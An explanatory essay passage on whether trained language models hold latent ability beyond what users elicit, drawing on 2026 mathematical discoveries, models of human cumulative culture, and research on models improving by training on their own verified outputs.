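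Greenblatt thought that progress in 2025 had been concentrated on skills that reinforcement learning improves easily. He expected much of the improvement in the next models, in 2026, to come from better pretraining, and he expected the gains to feel especially large on tasks where reinforcement learning helps less. If he was right, the older models lacked some of the ability behind those gains, so elicitation alone could not have produced all of them.

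### What skilled users get from the same model

In September 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who studies how people use AI, wrote in his newsletter One Useful Thing that people were barely using the abilities of existing models and often didn't understand them well. He thought GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were already good enough to transform large parts of the economy.

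Mollick's evidence was a set of personal projects. He asked Fable 5.1 to reconstruct the library of the novelist Umberto Eco in 3D. The model couldn't find a floor plan, so it worked out the rooms from a dozen videos, photographs of the bookcases and two catalogues. It then placed the about 5,000 books it could identify among 27,000 spaces on the shelves. Mollick estimated the job would have taken people weeks. He also gave GPT-6 Astra his new book and asked for a trailer. In 45 minutes, the model built an animated scene in Blender, a complicated 3D modelling program, and added a script, voices and music.

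Mollick defines the capability overhang as the gap between what models can do and what almost anyone is doing with them. His argument therefore mainly supports the kind of overhang that OpenAI described, in which people leave known ability unused. The trailer is weak evidence of the other kind, in which ability is undiscovered. Mollick had not known that the model could operate Blender, but its developer may have known.

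Comparing expert users with ordinary ones also mixes the model's ability with the user's. Mollick chose the projects, rejected the first joke in the trailer and asked for a more cinematic version. He says he knew enough about Eco and his own book to see where the AI went wrong. Some of the quality came from him, and better prompting wouldn't necessarily replace his contribution.

In other cases, the expert supplies very little. Mollick notes that models have absorbed ideas from many fields but tend not to use them unless a user knows to ask. His example is web design, where models often put a small headline above the main one. A user who knows that designers call this an eyebrow can have it removed with a few words, so the model could evidently have produced the better page from the start. One way to separate the two effects would be to give experts' prompts to beginners and see how much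 of the advantage remains. Even then, the best users' results would show only the ability that people have learned to draw out so far.

### Abilities found after release

The most direct evidence comes from abilities that people discover in models after release. The best-known case of 2026 involves the Jacobian conjecture, which is about polynomial maps. These use polynomial formulas to send each point in a space to another point. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. The conjecture, from 1939, was that if the determinant is the same everywhere and isn't zero, another polynomial map can undo the first.

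On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample that Claude Fable 5 had found:

(x, y, z) → ((1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z)

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Readers can check this by hand, and Fortune (2026) reports that others had verified the result by the next morning in London. The conjecture is still open for maps with two variables, according to NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026).

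Fable 5 was already public when Alpöge gave it the problem during the World Cup final. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* says that Anthropic had released it only a few weeks earlier. Alpöge announced the answer that night, which left no time to retrain the model.

The question was apparently new. *87年的数学猜想被AI轻松推翻，意味着什么* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), gives the fullest account. It reports that Alpöge's friend Akhil Mathew asked whether one could find a counterexample, and that Alpöge gave the model that task. NDTV reports only that he asked it to work on the conjecture. If Guancha is right, the request contained a valuable hint, since people had spent decades trying to prove the conjecture. But choosing between "true" and "false" takes only one bit of information, and the formula contains much more. Nearly all the work of finding it must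 have come from the model and the computation it used that evening.

Mathematicians disagree about how impressive this is. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* quotes Andrew Blumberg, who said it was exactly the kind of thing he would expect AI to do. There are a great many polynomials, he said, and machines can check them more easily than people can. But the model must have had some way of narrowing the search, because checking polynomials blindly would have been hopeless. A degree-seven polynomial in three variables, as here, can have 120 terms, so a map made of three of them can have 360 coefficients. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² maps to try.

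People moved quickly once they knew that a counterexample existed. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) cites an infinite family of counterexamples dated one day after the announcement. Van den Essen had published a book on the conjecture in 2000, and his own paper followed in September. If there is an elementary route, an older model might also have found it if asked. Testing models whose training data ended before July 2026 would be fairly cheap, and would show whether the ability was new in Fable 5 or had gone unnoticed in earlier models.

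Other famous results of the year aren't evidence of ability that people had missed in models they were already using, because they came from new models. NDTV reports that OpenAI used an internal model in May to disprove a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. The model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem was still in training.

Late discoveries can show that undiscovered ability exists, but their number is a poor estimate of how much. The count depends on how many people are looking and what they try, so it could rise just because a model has more users. It also leaves out failures, because people have probably given Fable 5 many other open problems that it couldn't solve, and people rarely announce those on social media.

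## How the comparison with the growth of human knowledge works

Since late discoveries can't show how much ability is still hidden in a model, some writers argue from a precedent instead, the growth of human knowledge. The argument goes like this:

1. Human brains have changed little over tens of thousands of years.
2. Human abilities have grown enormously in that time.
3. So the brains of 50,000 years ago could have supported far more than their owners did with them.
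4. A trained language model is also fixed, so it may be able to do far more than anyone has got out of it.

The claims about people are fairly sound. Applying them to language models is harder to defend, because a brain and a trained model are fixed in different senses.

### What stayed the same in people

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, describe how humans left Africa about 60,000 years ago and had settled most of the planet's major ecosystems by about 12,000 years ago. These humans adapted mainly through new tools and customs, and to a lesser extent through local genetic changes. Over a longer period, the brain also changed, tripling in size in the last few million years. Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that it grew mainly because storing more useful knowledge, much of it learned from others, was an advantage. On this view, the human brain had room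 for new knowledge because evolution had fitted it to absorb what other people know.

The brain's inherited design has stayed roughly constant. It corresponds to a model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) and its training procedure. Learning still changes the connections in each person's brain, and those connections are the closest human equivalent to a model's weights.

An adult from 50,000 years ago could not have solved an equation, however someone worded the request. A child from that time could probably have learned algebra in a modern school, but only after years of teaching. Algebra was therefore not latent in that adult in the way school mathematics is latent in a base model, which may need only a few hundred bytes to show it.

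Human history is good evidence that one design can support very different abilities, depending on what it learns. That is a reason to train new models, or to train existing ones much further. It is weaker evidence that already trained weights hold a comparable reserve of latent ability.

The closest human parallel to improving a model with fixed weights is the large gain adults get from writing, instruments and working with others, without long retraining. Muthukrishna and Henrich note that nobody alive could recreate their world in a single lifetime, and that explorers without local knowledge have repeatedly failed to survive in new environments. Much of what people can do depends on groups and their records, as some of what a model can do depends on its scaffold.

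### How groups keep and improve what they know

The best-known model of cumulative culture began as an explanation for the loss of technology in Tasmania. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) reports that Europeans later found Tasmanians using only about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. At one Tasmanian site, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by 3 to 1 about 7,000 years ago and by 15 to 1 about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared from the record soon afterwards.

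In Henrich's model, each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Copying is hard, so the most common result falls short of the teacher's skill by an amount α. Results also vary, with a spread β, and a few learners surpass the teacher through luck or experiment. The best of them becomes the next teacher. Using a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, Henrich derives the change in average skill per generation:

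change = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill grows only if the gain from having many learners to choose from outweighs the loss in copying, which requires

N > e^(α/β − 0.577)

If β = 1, a difficult skill with α = 8 has a threshold of about 1,670 learners. A group of 4,000 gains about 0.9 units of skill per generation, but a group of 1,000 loses about 0.5. For an easier skill with α = 7, the threshold is only about 620, so the group of 1,000 still improves. Isolation could therefore destroy complex skills while simple ones kept getting better. Henrich thinks this happened in Tasmania, where stone tools became somewhat finer as bone tools vanished.

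Population size enters the formula only through a logarithm, so ten times as many learners add 2.3β per generation, whereas any reduction in α adds its full amount. Accurate copying is also central in the simulations of *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*. In populations that already relied on learning from others, social learning and large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying was more than 85% faithful. The threshold rose to nearly 100% if the population started with individuals who mostly learned alone.

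Variation matters too, because learners who all copied the same teacher perfectly would never improve on the teacher. Muthukrishna and Henrich trace most innovation to luck, small improvements and new combinations of existing ideas. Charles Goodyear already knew what was wrong with ordinary rubber, but he discovered vulcanised rubber by luck, when some rubber touched a hot stove. Darwin and Wallace arrived separately at natural selection after reading some of the same books and travelling among islands. People don't always need to understand an improvement to keep it. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* describes experiments in which participants accumulated solutions by copying selectively, without understanding why the solutions worked.

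The Tasmanian case is disputed. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argue that bone points are the only kind of artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up. Bone points took a few simple steps to make, and Tasmanians kept making woven baskets and seaworthy canoes, which were harder. Vaesen and colleagues also object that population size stops having an effect if people learn only from their parents or copy whatever is most common. Of the eight studies they found that tested population size alongside another possible cause, such as environmental risk, only two supported an effect of size.

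Henrich, Boyd and colleagues point out in their reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, that the relevant number is how many people share information, which a census of one group doesn't measure. They also show that learners need to copy the best person only some of the time. If they copy their parents the rest of the time, change is slower but goes in the same direction. Vaesen and colleagues then clarified, in *Reply to Henrich et al* (2016), that they objected to using population size to explain the archaeological record but had not rejected its relevance outright.

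Experiments have given mixed results on whether larger populations accumulate more skill. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite three sets of laboratory studies in which access to more teachers helped skill accumulate on sufficiently complex tasks. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019), people built paper planes over several generations, and the smaller populations improved most. A larger population probably helps only under certain conditions, such as when a task is so hard that few people copy it well. The case that faithful copying and useful variation matter looks stronger than the case that population size alone does.

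Specialisation may explain some of the effects that people attribute to population size. Vaesen and colleagues note that larger societies tend to divide up work, so a blacksmith can spend a lifetime on one craft. Each craft then has fewer teachers than if everyone practised it. Under Henrich's formula this should harm the craft, yet the society as a whole can maintain more complex skills.

### What the growth has cost

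Counts of scientific publications give a rough idea of how fast knowledge has grown. *Growth rates of modern science* (2020) estimates long-run growth of 5.07% a year in the life sciences and 5.51% in the physical and technical sciences, which means output doubles every 14.0 and 12.9 years respectively. At those rates, annual output grows about 140-fold and 210-fold in a century. But paper counts are a poor measure of ability, and much of the increase reflects more people writing papers.

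The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, separate effort from results with a simple identity:

economic growth = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures growth by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Since the 1930s, American research effort has risen by a factor of 23 while productivity growth has fallen by almost half, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease.

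Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage. They acknowledge that a title about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve would be more accurate. Under their definition, researchers could be as inventive as ever and still produce fewer ideas, because each invention could add a smaller percentage to a larger total. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, found something like this in 45 years of data on American firms. Patents per unit of research spending rose, but firms grew less after accounting for growth in their patents.

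Modern growth came partly from getting more out of the same brains, but it also took many more researchers, and steady exponential growth kept requiring more of them. Anyone who uses human history as a precedent for AI has to account for that growing need for researchers.

### Accumulated content or better design

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether an AI could rapidly improve itself far beyond human control (*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). They disagreed partly about why humans are so much more capable than chimpanzees. Yudkowsky stressed that chimpanzees can't work as scientists in human society, which suggests that a modest change in brain design can make an enormous difference. Hanson replied in *Debating Yudkowsky* that the key human advantage was accumulating insights through culture.

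Hanson applied the same idea to AI. He admired Cyc, a project that set out to give a computer a vast store of knowledge, and agreed with its founder that AI researchers overrated architecture. If so, progress would come mainly from content that many groups built and shared, and no single system would be likely to get far ahead of the others.

Language models have partly confirmed both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's views. Their abilities depend on a huge stock of human writing, as Hanson's emphasis on content suggests. But they acquired those abilities through a general learning method with little hand-built knowledge, and a commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* thinks Hanson's view implied that deep learning couldn't work. Developers also tend to train each new base model from scratch rather than add to the old one, which fits Yudkowsky's view better.

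The chimpanzee is also a problem for the analogy, because its brain is a fixed design too and human culture has never turned one into a scientist. Even if some fixed designs have large reserves, not all do, and we can't tell from human history whether a given model has them. The difference between humans and chimpanzees may be mostly a matter of brain size. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on the differences between brains and artificial networks, notes that human brains look increasingly like scaled-up primate brains, and that no one has found a special design in them. If so, a larger model may gain more from the same accumulated knowledge than a smaller one, much as the larger Qwen model learned from 29 worked solutions that did little for the smaller versions.

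François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, drew the opposite conclusion from the human precedent in a 2017 essay. He argued that a single clever machine won't improve itself explosively, because a civilisation full of clever people can't. Civilisation already improves itself recursively, he wrote, since science produces instruments, computers and methods that scientists use to do more science. Yet he judged that progress has been roughly linear, even though the number of researchers doubles every 15 to 20 years and their computers keep getting faster. Physics, for example, advanced about as much from 1900 to 1950 as from 1950 to 2000. Chollet blamed harder problems, the growing difficulty of coordinating large fields, and the longer training each scientist needs.

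The figures from Bloom and colleagues support Chollet's point that effort has risen, but the number of transistors on a chip kept growing by a roughly steady percentage, which is much faster than linear growth. His claim of linear progress also depends on the period chosen, since the last 300 years look like an explosion compared with the previous 50,000.

Yudkowsky usually answers such arguments by saying that people have improved their schools, books, computers and almost everything else except the brains they think with. An AI that could redesign its own mind could also improve the thing that makes the improvements. This is a good reply for AI systems that build new models, but it doesn't support the case for elicitation alone. A system that improves its prompts, notes and tools while its weights stay the same is much like human civilisation, which Chollet's argument fits best.

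Another reply, which applies even if the weights never change, is that a company with enough chips can start thousands of copies of a trained model at once, whereas the number of human researchers can grow only as fast as people can raise and educate them. Adding copies would speed up the process by which human knowledge grows, but it would not remove the diminishing returns. Working out how these two effects balance requires formal growth models.

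### What models have already inherited

People 50,000 years ago lacked nearly all the knowledge humans have since accumulated, but a language model takes in a large part of the written record during pretraining. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* observes that even a poor model in 2024 had far broader knowledge than any individual. Humans moved slowly from the experience of one lifetime to the knowledge of thousands of generations, and a model makes that jump in a few months. That part of the human gain is already in the model's weights, so counting it again as future potential would be a mistake.

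If many innovations come from combining ideas that had been kept apart, as Muthukrishna and Henrich argue, then a model trained on the literature of every field may contain the ideas for many useful combinations that nobody has made. *LMs as cultural technologies, from conveying knowledge to creating it?*, a 2023 blog post, compares language models to writing and the printing press, which improved how people pass on knowledge. It argues that finding a good research problem depends mostly on an accurate overview of what people already know, so a system that excels at giving such overviews is already close to creating knowledge. But it also expects that combining large amounts of information well will require new ideas, not just larger models.

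Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how AI might work like the brain, doubts that the human precedent applies to language models. Humanity developed language, mathematics and science without an older civilisation to copy from, by repeatedly inventing concepts, keeping the ones that worked and building on them. A language model mostly acquired its concepts by imitating people who already had them. Byrnes argues that the ability to reproduce concepts is different from the ability to develop them. A model could therefore seem expert in everything people have written about and still struggle a few steps beyond it.

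Mathematical results from 2026 rule out a strong version of this argument, in which models can only repeat what is in their training data. Nobody had previously written down the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture or the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. Reinforcement learning weakens the argument further, because the model learns from the results of its own attempts as well as from imitation. But people had posed both mathematical problems using existing concepts. Byrnes's doubt is about much longer chains of invention, in which each new idea makes the next one possible. A run of a few days on one problem is only weak evidence about such chains.

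### Keeping what is learned

A person who solves a hard problem usually remembers something useful about it. Most language models don't, because their weights stay the same while people use them. A model can build on a discovery later in the same task, but loses it afterwards unless someone saves it as a note or uses it for further training. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* lists this lack of learning during use among the disadvantages of language models. Poor memory alone doesn't explain this, since the same essay points out that a model can memorise whole pages after training on them once, which hardly anyone can do after one reading. But people seem to need far less data to learn a general skill.

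Notes work well for recording a fact, a proof or a tested piece of code, but less well for a skill that is hard to put into words, such as noticing when an experiment looks wrong. Byrnes makes the related point that a frozen model might imitate what a student would say today, but years of study change the student's brain, and a model that only imitates has no equivalent change. Retraining the model on its own successful work would be closer to what the student does, but it changes the weights and so goes beyond elicitation in the narrowest sense.

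AI systems have a clear advantage in sharing what they do learn. Two copies of a model can exchange a file without losing a character, and a developer can copy an improved set of weights to every machine. In Henrich's model, this means α is close to zero for anything stored exactly. Any number of agents could then improve from one round to the next, as long as their attempts varied. With no copying loss, the formula gives a gain per round of about 5.2β for 100 agents and 9.8β for 10,000, so a hundred times as many agents would less than double the gain.

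Henrich built the formula for human learners, so applying it to copies of a model is only an illustration, but it suggests why large numbers of copies might help less than expected. Copies with the same weights tend to make similar mistakes, so β may be small, and 10,000 copies may produce far fewer than 10,000 independent ideas. Constant communication could make this worse. Muthukrishna and Henrich report theoretical and experimental work in which too many connections reduced variety because everyone copied the same successful people. They think human society is still far from that point, but agents that all read the same message board could reach it quickly.

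Henrich's learners also know who is the most skilled. Agents without a good verifier may pass on a mistake as faithfully as a discovery.

### Experiments with generations of agents

A few experiments have tested whether language model agents can accumulate culture while their weights stay the same. In 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents play a donation game over several generations. Recipients gained more than donors gave up, and agents could see how others had recently behaved. The most successful agents carried over to the next generation, and new agents could learn from their strategies. Groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored much higher than groups running Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than groups running GPT-4o. Results also differed between runs of the same model.

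The experiment suggests that passing on strategies can help some fixed models and not others. It is weaker evidence that the agents discovered a new strategy, because people have written a great deal about cooperation in such games. The agents may have needed several generations to settle on a strategy that was already in their training data.

Also in 2024, Eleni Nisioti and colleagues had groups of agents play Little Alchemy 2, a game about combining elements to make new ones. Groups whose connections changed over time did better than groups in which every agent shared information with all the others. This result fits the warning about too much connection, and the same pattern appears in some human groups.

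Jérémy Perez and colleagues studied what gets lost when texts pass along chains of language models, as in the children's game of telephone. They measured properties such as length, positivity and toxicity. The texts tended to drift towards values of these properties that the models favoured, and drifted more when the instructions were more open-ended. Agents can therefore copy a text exactly only by passing on the original file. If each agent rewrites what it received, errors accumulate and tend to go in the same direction.

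The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem avoided this by sharing computer-checked theorems. That may be the best example so far of cumulative work by a fixed model, although the agents followed a proof that people had already written. In a stronger test, agents would work in an unfamiliar field and record their methods in notes over many generations, and researchers would then check whether new agents with those notes could solve problems that earlier ones could not. The test would also need a comparison group with the same total computation but no inherited notes, since later generations might otherwise do better just because there had been more attempts.

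### Models that know only the past

Modern models have read so much that it is hard to tell whether they have discovered something or recalled it. One way around this is to train a model only on old texts and ask it to make discoveries that came later. Such a model would also still have much of the growth in human knowledge left to reproduce.

Researchers have begun to build models like this. A group at the University of Zurich trained Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models, on texts with cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946. In 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. Given example programs in Python, a language that appeared some 60 years later, talkie could solve a few very simple problems, sometimes by making small changes to an example. It did far worse than a model trained on modern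 text. The successes show that a model can apply old knowledge to something new, but solving these problems is much easier than inventing programming.

Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, which The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. The test is whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Much of the necessary knowledge already existed. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and connected gravity with acceleration. Mathematicians had worked out how to describe curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory allowed, which would give the system one way to check its answer.

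The meaning of a success would depend on how the system achieved it. If it needed only a good prompt, its weights must have already held most of the theory in scattered form, which would be remarkable evidence of latent capability. If it needed thousands of agents working for months and building on one another's notes, the process would be closer to cumulative culture and would count strongly against Byrnes's doubt about long chains of invention. If it first needed a great deal of reinforcement learning on physics problems, the new training would explain some of the success.

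The researchers would have to be very careful about what they gave away. A few misdated later texts could reveal the answer, and some knowledge of later events did slip past the filters used for talkie. Asking for a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity would also tell the system which problem to work on, and suggesting that space might be curved would give away much of the solution.

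A failure would be harder to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than a modern model trains on, so the system might fail because it was a weak model. Testing it on easier discoveries from the same years would help show whether that was the reason. If the system could derive Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom but not general relativity, that would give a rough idea of how far it could go beyond its training text. If it couldn't derive any later discovery and also did badly on ordinary physics problems from 1911, the test would show little about whether language models can build knowledge the way people did.

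## Whether a model can improve by training on its own output

A model's weights don't change while people use it, so one way to make it keep what it has worked out is to train it on its own successful answers. The loop has four steps:

1. The model writes one or more answers to each of a set of problems.
2. A verifier judges the answers.
3. The developer trains the model on the answers that passed.
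4. The improved model starts again from step 1.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does much the same in smaller steps, and also makes failed answers less likely. In the purest form of the loop, the model judges its own answers without any outside information. But most of the well-known successes used feedback from a game's rules, an answer key or running code.

### From game playing to self-set problems

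The loop first worked in games. In 2017, Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced expert iteration, in which a fast "apprentice" network suggests moves and a slower "expert" uses those suggestions to search ahead for better ones. The apprentice learns to imitate the expert, so the next search starts from better suggestions. DeepMind's AlphaZero used a similar loop to reach superhuman strength at chess and Go without learning from human games. The rules determined who had won, and because the system played against itself, its opponent improved as fast as it did.

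*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) brought the idea to language models. They had thousands of questions with final answers but no worked solutions. They showed GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, a few worked examples and had it write out its reasoning for every question. If the final answer was right, they kept the reasoning and fine-tuned on it. Each round of fine-tuning started from the original model to avoid overfitting, though *AdaSTaR* (2025) notes that several later methods continue from the most recently trained model.

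At first, GPT-J got less than 1% of two-digit additions right and almost none of the longer ones. After 16 rounds, it got 89.5% right on additions of numbers with up to five digits. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, the loop raised accuracy from 36.6% to 68.8%, compared with 60.0% for a copy trained to give the answer directly. On GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 3.1% to 10.1% in 36 rounds.

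People still had to supply the questions and answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed that requirement by having one model both set and solve problems. As the setter, the model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. As the solver, it gets two of the program, input and output, and must work out the third. When the program is missing, it gets several inputs with their outputs. Python also checks the solver's answer.

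A setter could make its problems trivial or impossible, so its reward depends on r, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

setter's reward = 0 if r = 0 or r = 1, and 1 − r otherwise

The reward is highest for problems that the solver solves rarely but at least once. If the solver makes eight attempts, the expected reward peaks for problems it can solve about a quarter of the time. As the solver improves, those problems become too easy and the setter has to find harder ones.

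Average scores on programming and mathematics tests rose by 5.7 points for a coding model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, though it had practised only on programs. Zhao and colleagues report that their system beat earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-chosen examples by 1.8 points on average.

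The gains are less impressive next to ordinary post-training. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark of 32.8% for a 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model and 40.1% for its coding version. Alibaba's post-trained Qwen2.5 model of the same size scored 49.7%. The comparison wasn't controlled, but it suggests that training on self-set problems left a good deal of ability untapped.

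R-Zero, another system from 2025, does not use Python. One copy of a model sets problems, another solves them, and training treats the solver's most common answer as correct. Training can therefore include problems that no program can check, but a label is wrong whenever the solver's most common answer is wrong.

### How a model can learn from itself at all

A theorem called the data-processing inequality implies that training a model only on its own answers and judgements can't create information. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that such training can still help, because a model may contain a good answer that is hard to draw out by generating text in the usual way.

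Suppose a model starts its answer with "A" 60% of the time and with "B" 40% of the time. After "A", it is equally likely to give any of ten answers. After "B", it always gives the same one. The "B" answer therefore has a probability of 40%, while each "A" answer has only 6%. A program that picks the most likely word at every step will start with "A" and miss the most probable answer. Sampling many complete answers and comparing their probabilities would find it quickly. In general, a model can easily calculate the probability of a given answer, but finding the most probable of all possible answers can be intractable.

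Huang and colleagues use the term "sharpening" for training that shifts a model towards the answers it rates most highly. Their theory uses the simplest rating, which is the answer's probability under the original model. A model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of prompts, it gives the top-rated answer with probability at least 1 − δ.

The cost depends on how often the original model already gives that answer. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

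C = average over prompts of 1 / (probability of the top-rated answer)

If the top-rated answer has a probability of 1/2 on half the prompts and 1/1,000 on the rest, C is (2 + 1,000) / 2 = 501, and almost all of that comes from the prompts where the top-rated answer is rare. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows in proportion to C. Sampling about C/ε answers per prompt and fine-tuning on the best ones comes close to this minimum.

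They also prove that reinforcement learning can avoid the dependence on C if it deliberately explores unlikely answers and the model has a simple enough mathematical structure. Nobody knows whether large language models do. Exploration would still lead to the answer that the original model rates most highly, which may be wrong.

Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question, kept the most probable one and fine-tuned the model on these answers. For Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Mini, accuracy on MATH rose by 19% relative to always taking the most likely next word, but on GSM8K it rose by less than 2%. When they selected answers without training, sampling more answers sometimes made results worse. Short answers tend to have higher probabilities, so selection can favour answers that skip the reasoning. This may be one reason power sampling, which also favours probable answers, recovered so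 little of the gain from reinforcement learning on hard problems.

### When judging is easier than answering

A model can also judge an answer by reading it and deciding whether it is right. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much this helps. If J is the average score of a model's answers, the generation-verification gap is

gap = J(answers that the verifier accepts) − J(all answers)

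For example, suppose 40 of a model's 100 answers are right, and it accepts 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. It then accepts 32 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so 57% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 40% of all its answers, a gap of 17 points. If it accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, however strict it was.

Song and colleagues identify three conditions for improvement. A model's answers must vary in quality, its judgements must help separate good answers from bad ones, and training must reproduce the quality of the accepted answers. The accepted answers are then better on average than the model's answers as a whole, and a round of training improves the model by at least that difference, minus any quality lost in training.

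The gain from filtering varied greatly between tasks. On trivia questions, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model got 41% right, and filtering its answers added less than one point. On small sudoku puzzles, the same model solved 8.8%, and filtering added 17 points. Sudoku solutions are easy to check in principle, but the Qwen2 models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained almost nothing, apparently because they couldn't check them reliably. Some of the smallest models couldn't improve on school mathematics either.

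Larger models benefited more. With one way of judging answers, the gap, measured as a share of the room left for improvement, grew roughly with the logarithm of pretraining computation. Larger models may therefore have more latent ability that they can draw out themselves, although the study covered only models from 2024 or earlier.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight open models, which learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce the fact themselves. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern with sports results and share prices. These findings complicate the earlier result on trivia but don't contradict it, because here the researchers supplied the answer to be judged. A model that filters its own answers can only choose among those it generates, so being able to recognise the right answer doesn't help if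 the model never generates it.

### An example with three kinds of problem

A simple example shows how much a loop can gain and why it stops. Suppose that 40% of a set of problems are easy for a model, which solves each with a chance of 0.5 per attempt. Another 30% are hard, with a chance of 0.01, and it never solves the remaining 30%, which are impossible for it. Then

pass@1 = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0 ≈ 20%

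pass@256 = 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.99^256) + 0.3 × 0 ≈ 68%

Suppose the model makes 256 attempts at every problem, a perfect verifier identifies the correct answers, and the model is trained on them. If this distillation works perfectly, the model will solve 68% of the problems on its first attempt. That would more than triple its score without any new pretraining, and someone who saw only this first round might expect a similar gain from a second.

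In the second round, the model could find right answers to the few hard problems it missed in the first, which would raise its score to 70% at most. The score would then stop rising, because no right answer to an impossible problem ever reaches the training set.

The result changes if training generalises. Practice on the hard problems might teach the model a method that also solves a third of the impossible ones once in every hundred attempts. Those problems would then count as hard, and the ceiling would rise from 70% to 80%. The loop would continue as long as each round made enough impossible problems solvable.

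This happened in Zelikman and colleagues' arithmetic experiment. Without extra help, the model did badly on sums of a given length until it was good at sums one digit shorter, and then improved on the longer ones. Addition is an unusually favourable case, because the same procedure works at every length.

An imperfect verifier reduces the gain sharply. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones, and the developer trains on one accepted answer per problem, chosen at random. The accepted answer would be right for about 95% of the easy problems, 17% of the hard ones and none of the impossible ones. Perfect distillation would raise the score to only 43%, and the model would also learn a particular wrong answer to every impossible problem.

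### Where the loops stall

Real training loops stall about as quickly as the one in this example. Song and colleagues trained Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on their own filtered answers to GSM8K, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size. For the two smaller models, some of the first round's gain came from learning to put the answer in the required format.

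Part of the problem is that the models' answers become less varied, as often happens with reinforcement learning. Pass@k rose from round to round for small k but fell for large k. The models probably misclassified some rare correct answers as wrong and rejected them. Once a model gives nearly the same answer every time, a verifier has no better answer to select.

Qi and colleagues ran a cleaner test with logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver must work out who is which from what they say, and each extra person doubles the number of possibilities. Google's Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. Training then made the model prefer answers that most of its judgements called correct to those that most called incorrect. It practised only on puzzles with two or three people.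 The table shows the percentage solved:

| | 2–3 people | 6–8 people | All sizes | All sizes, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 | 78.0 |
| One round with its own labels | 70.9 | 17.5 | 40.7 | 77.4 |
| Two rounds | 74.2 | 20.3 | 43.3 | 78.2 |
| Three rounds | 75.2 | 19.7 | 44.1 | 78.8 |
| One round with its own labels, then one with true answers | 82.4 | 30.2 | 53.2 | not reported |

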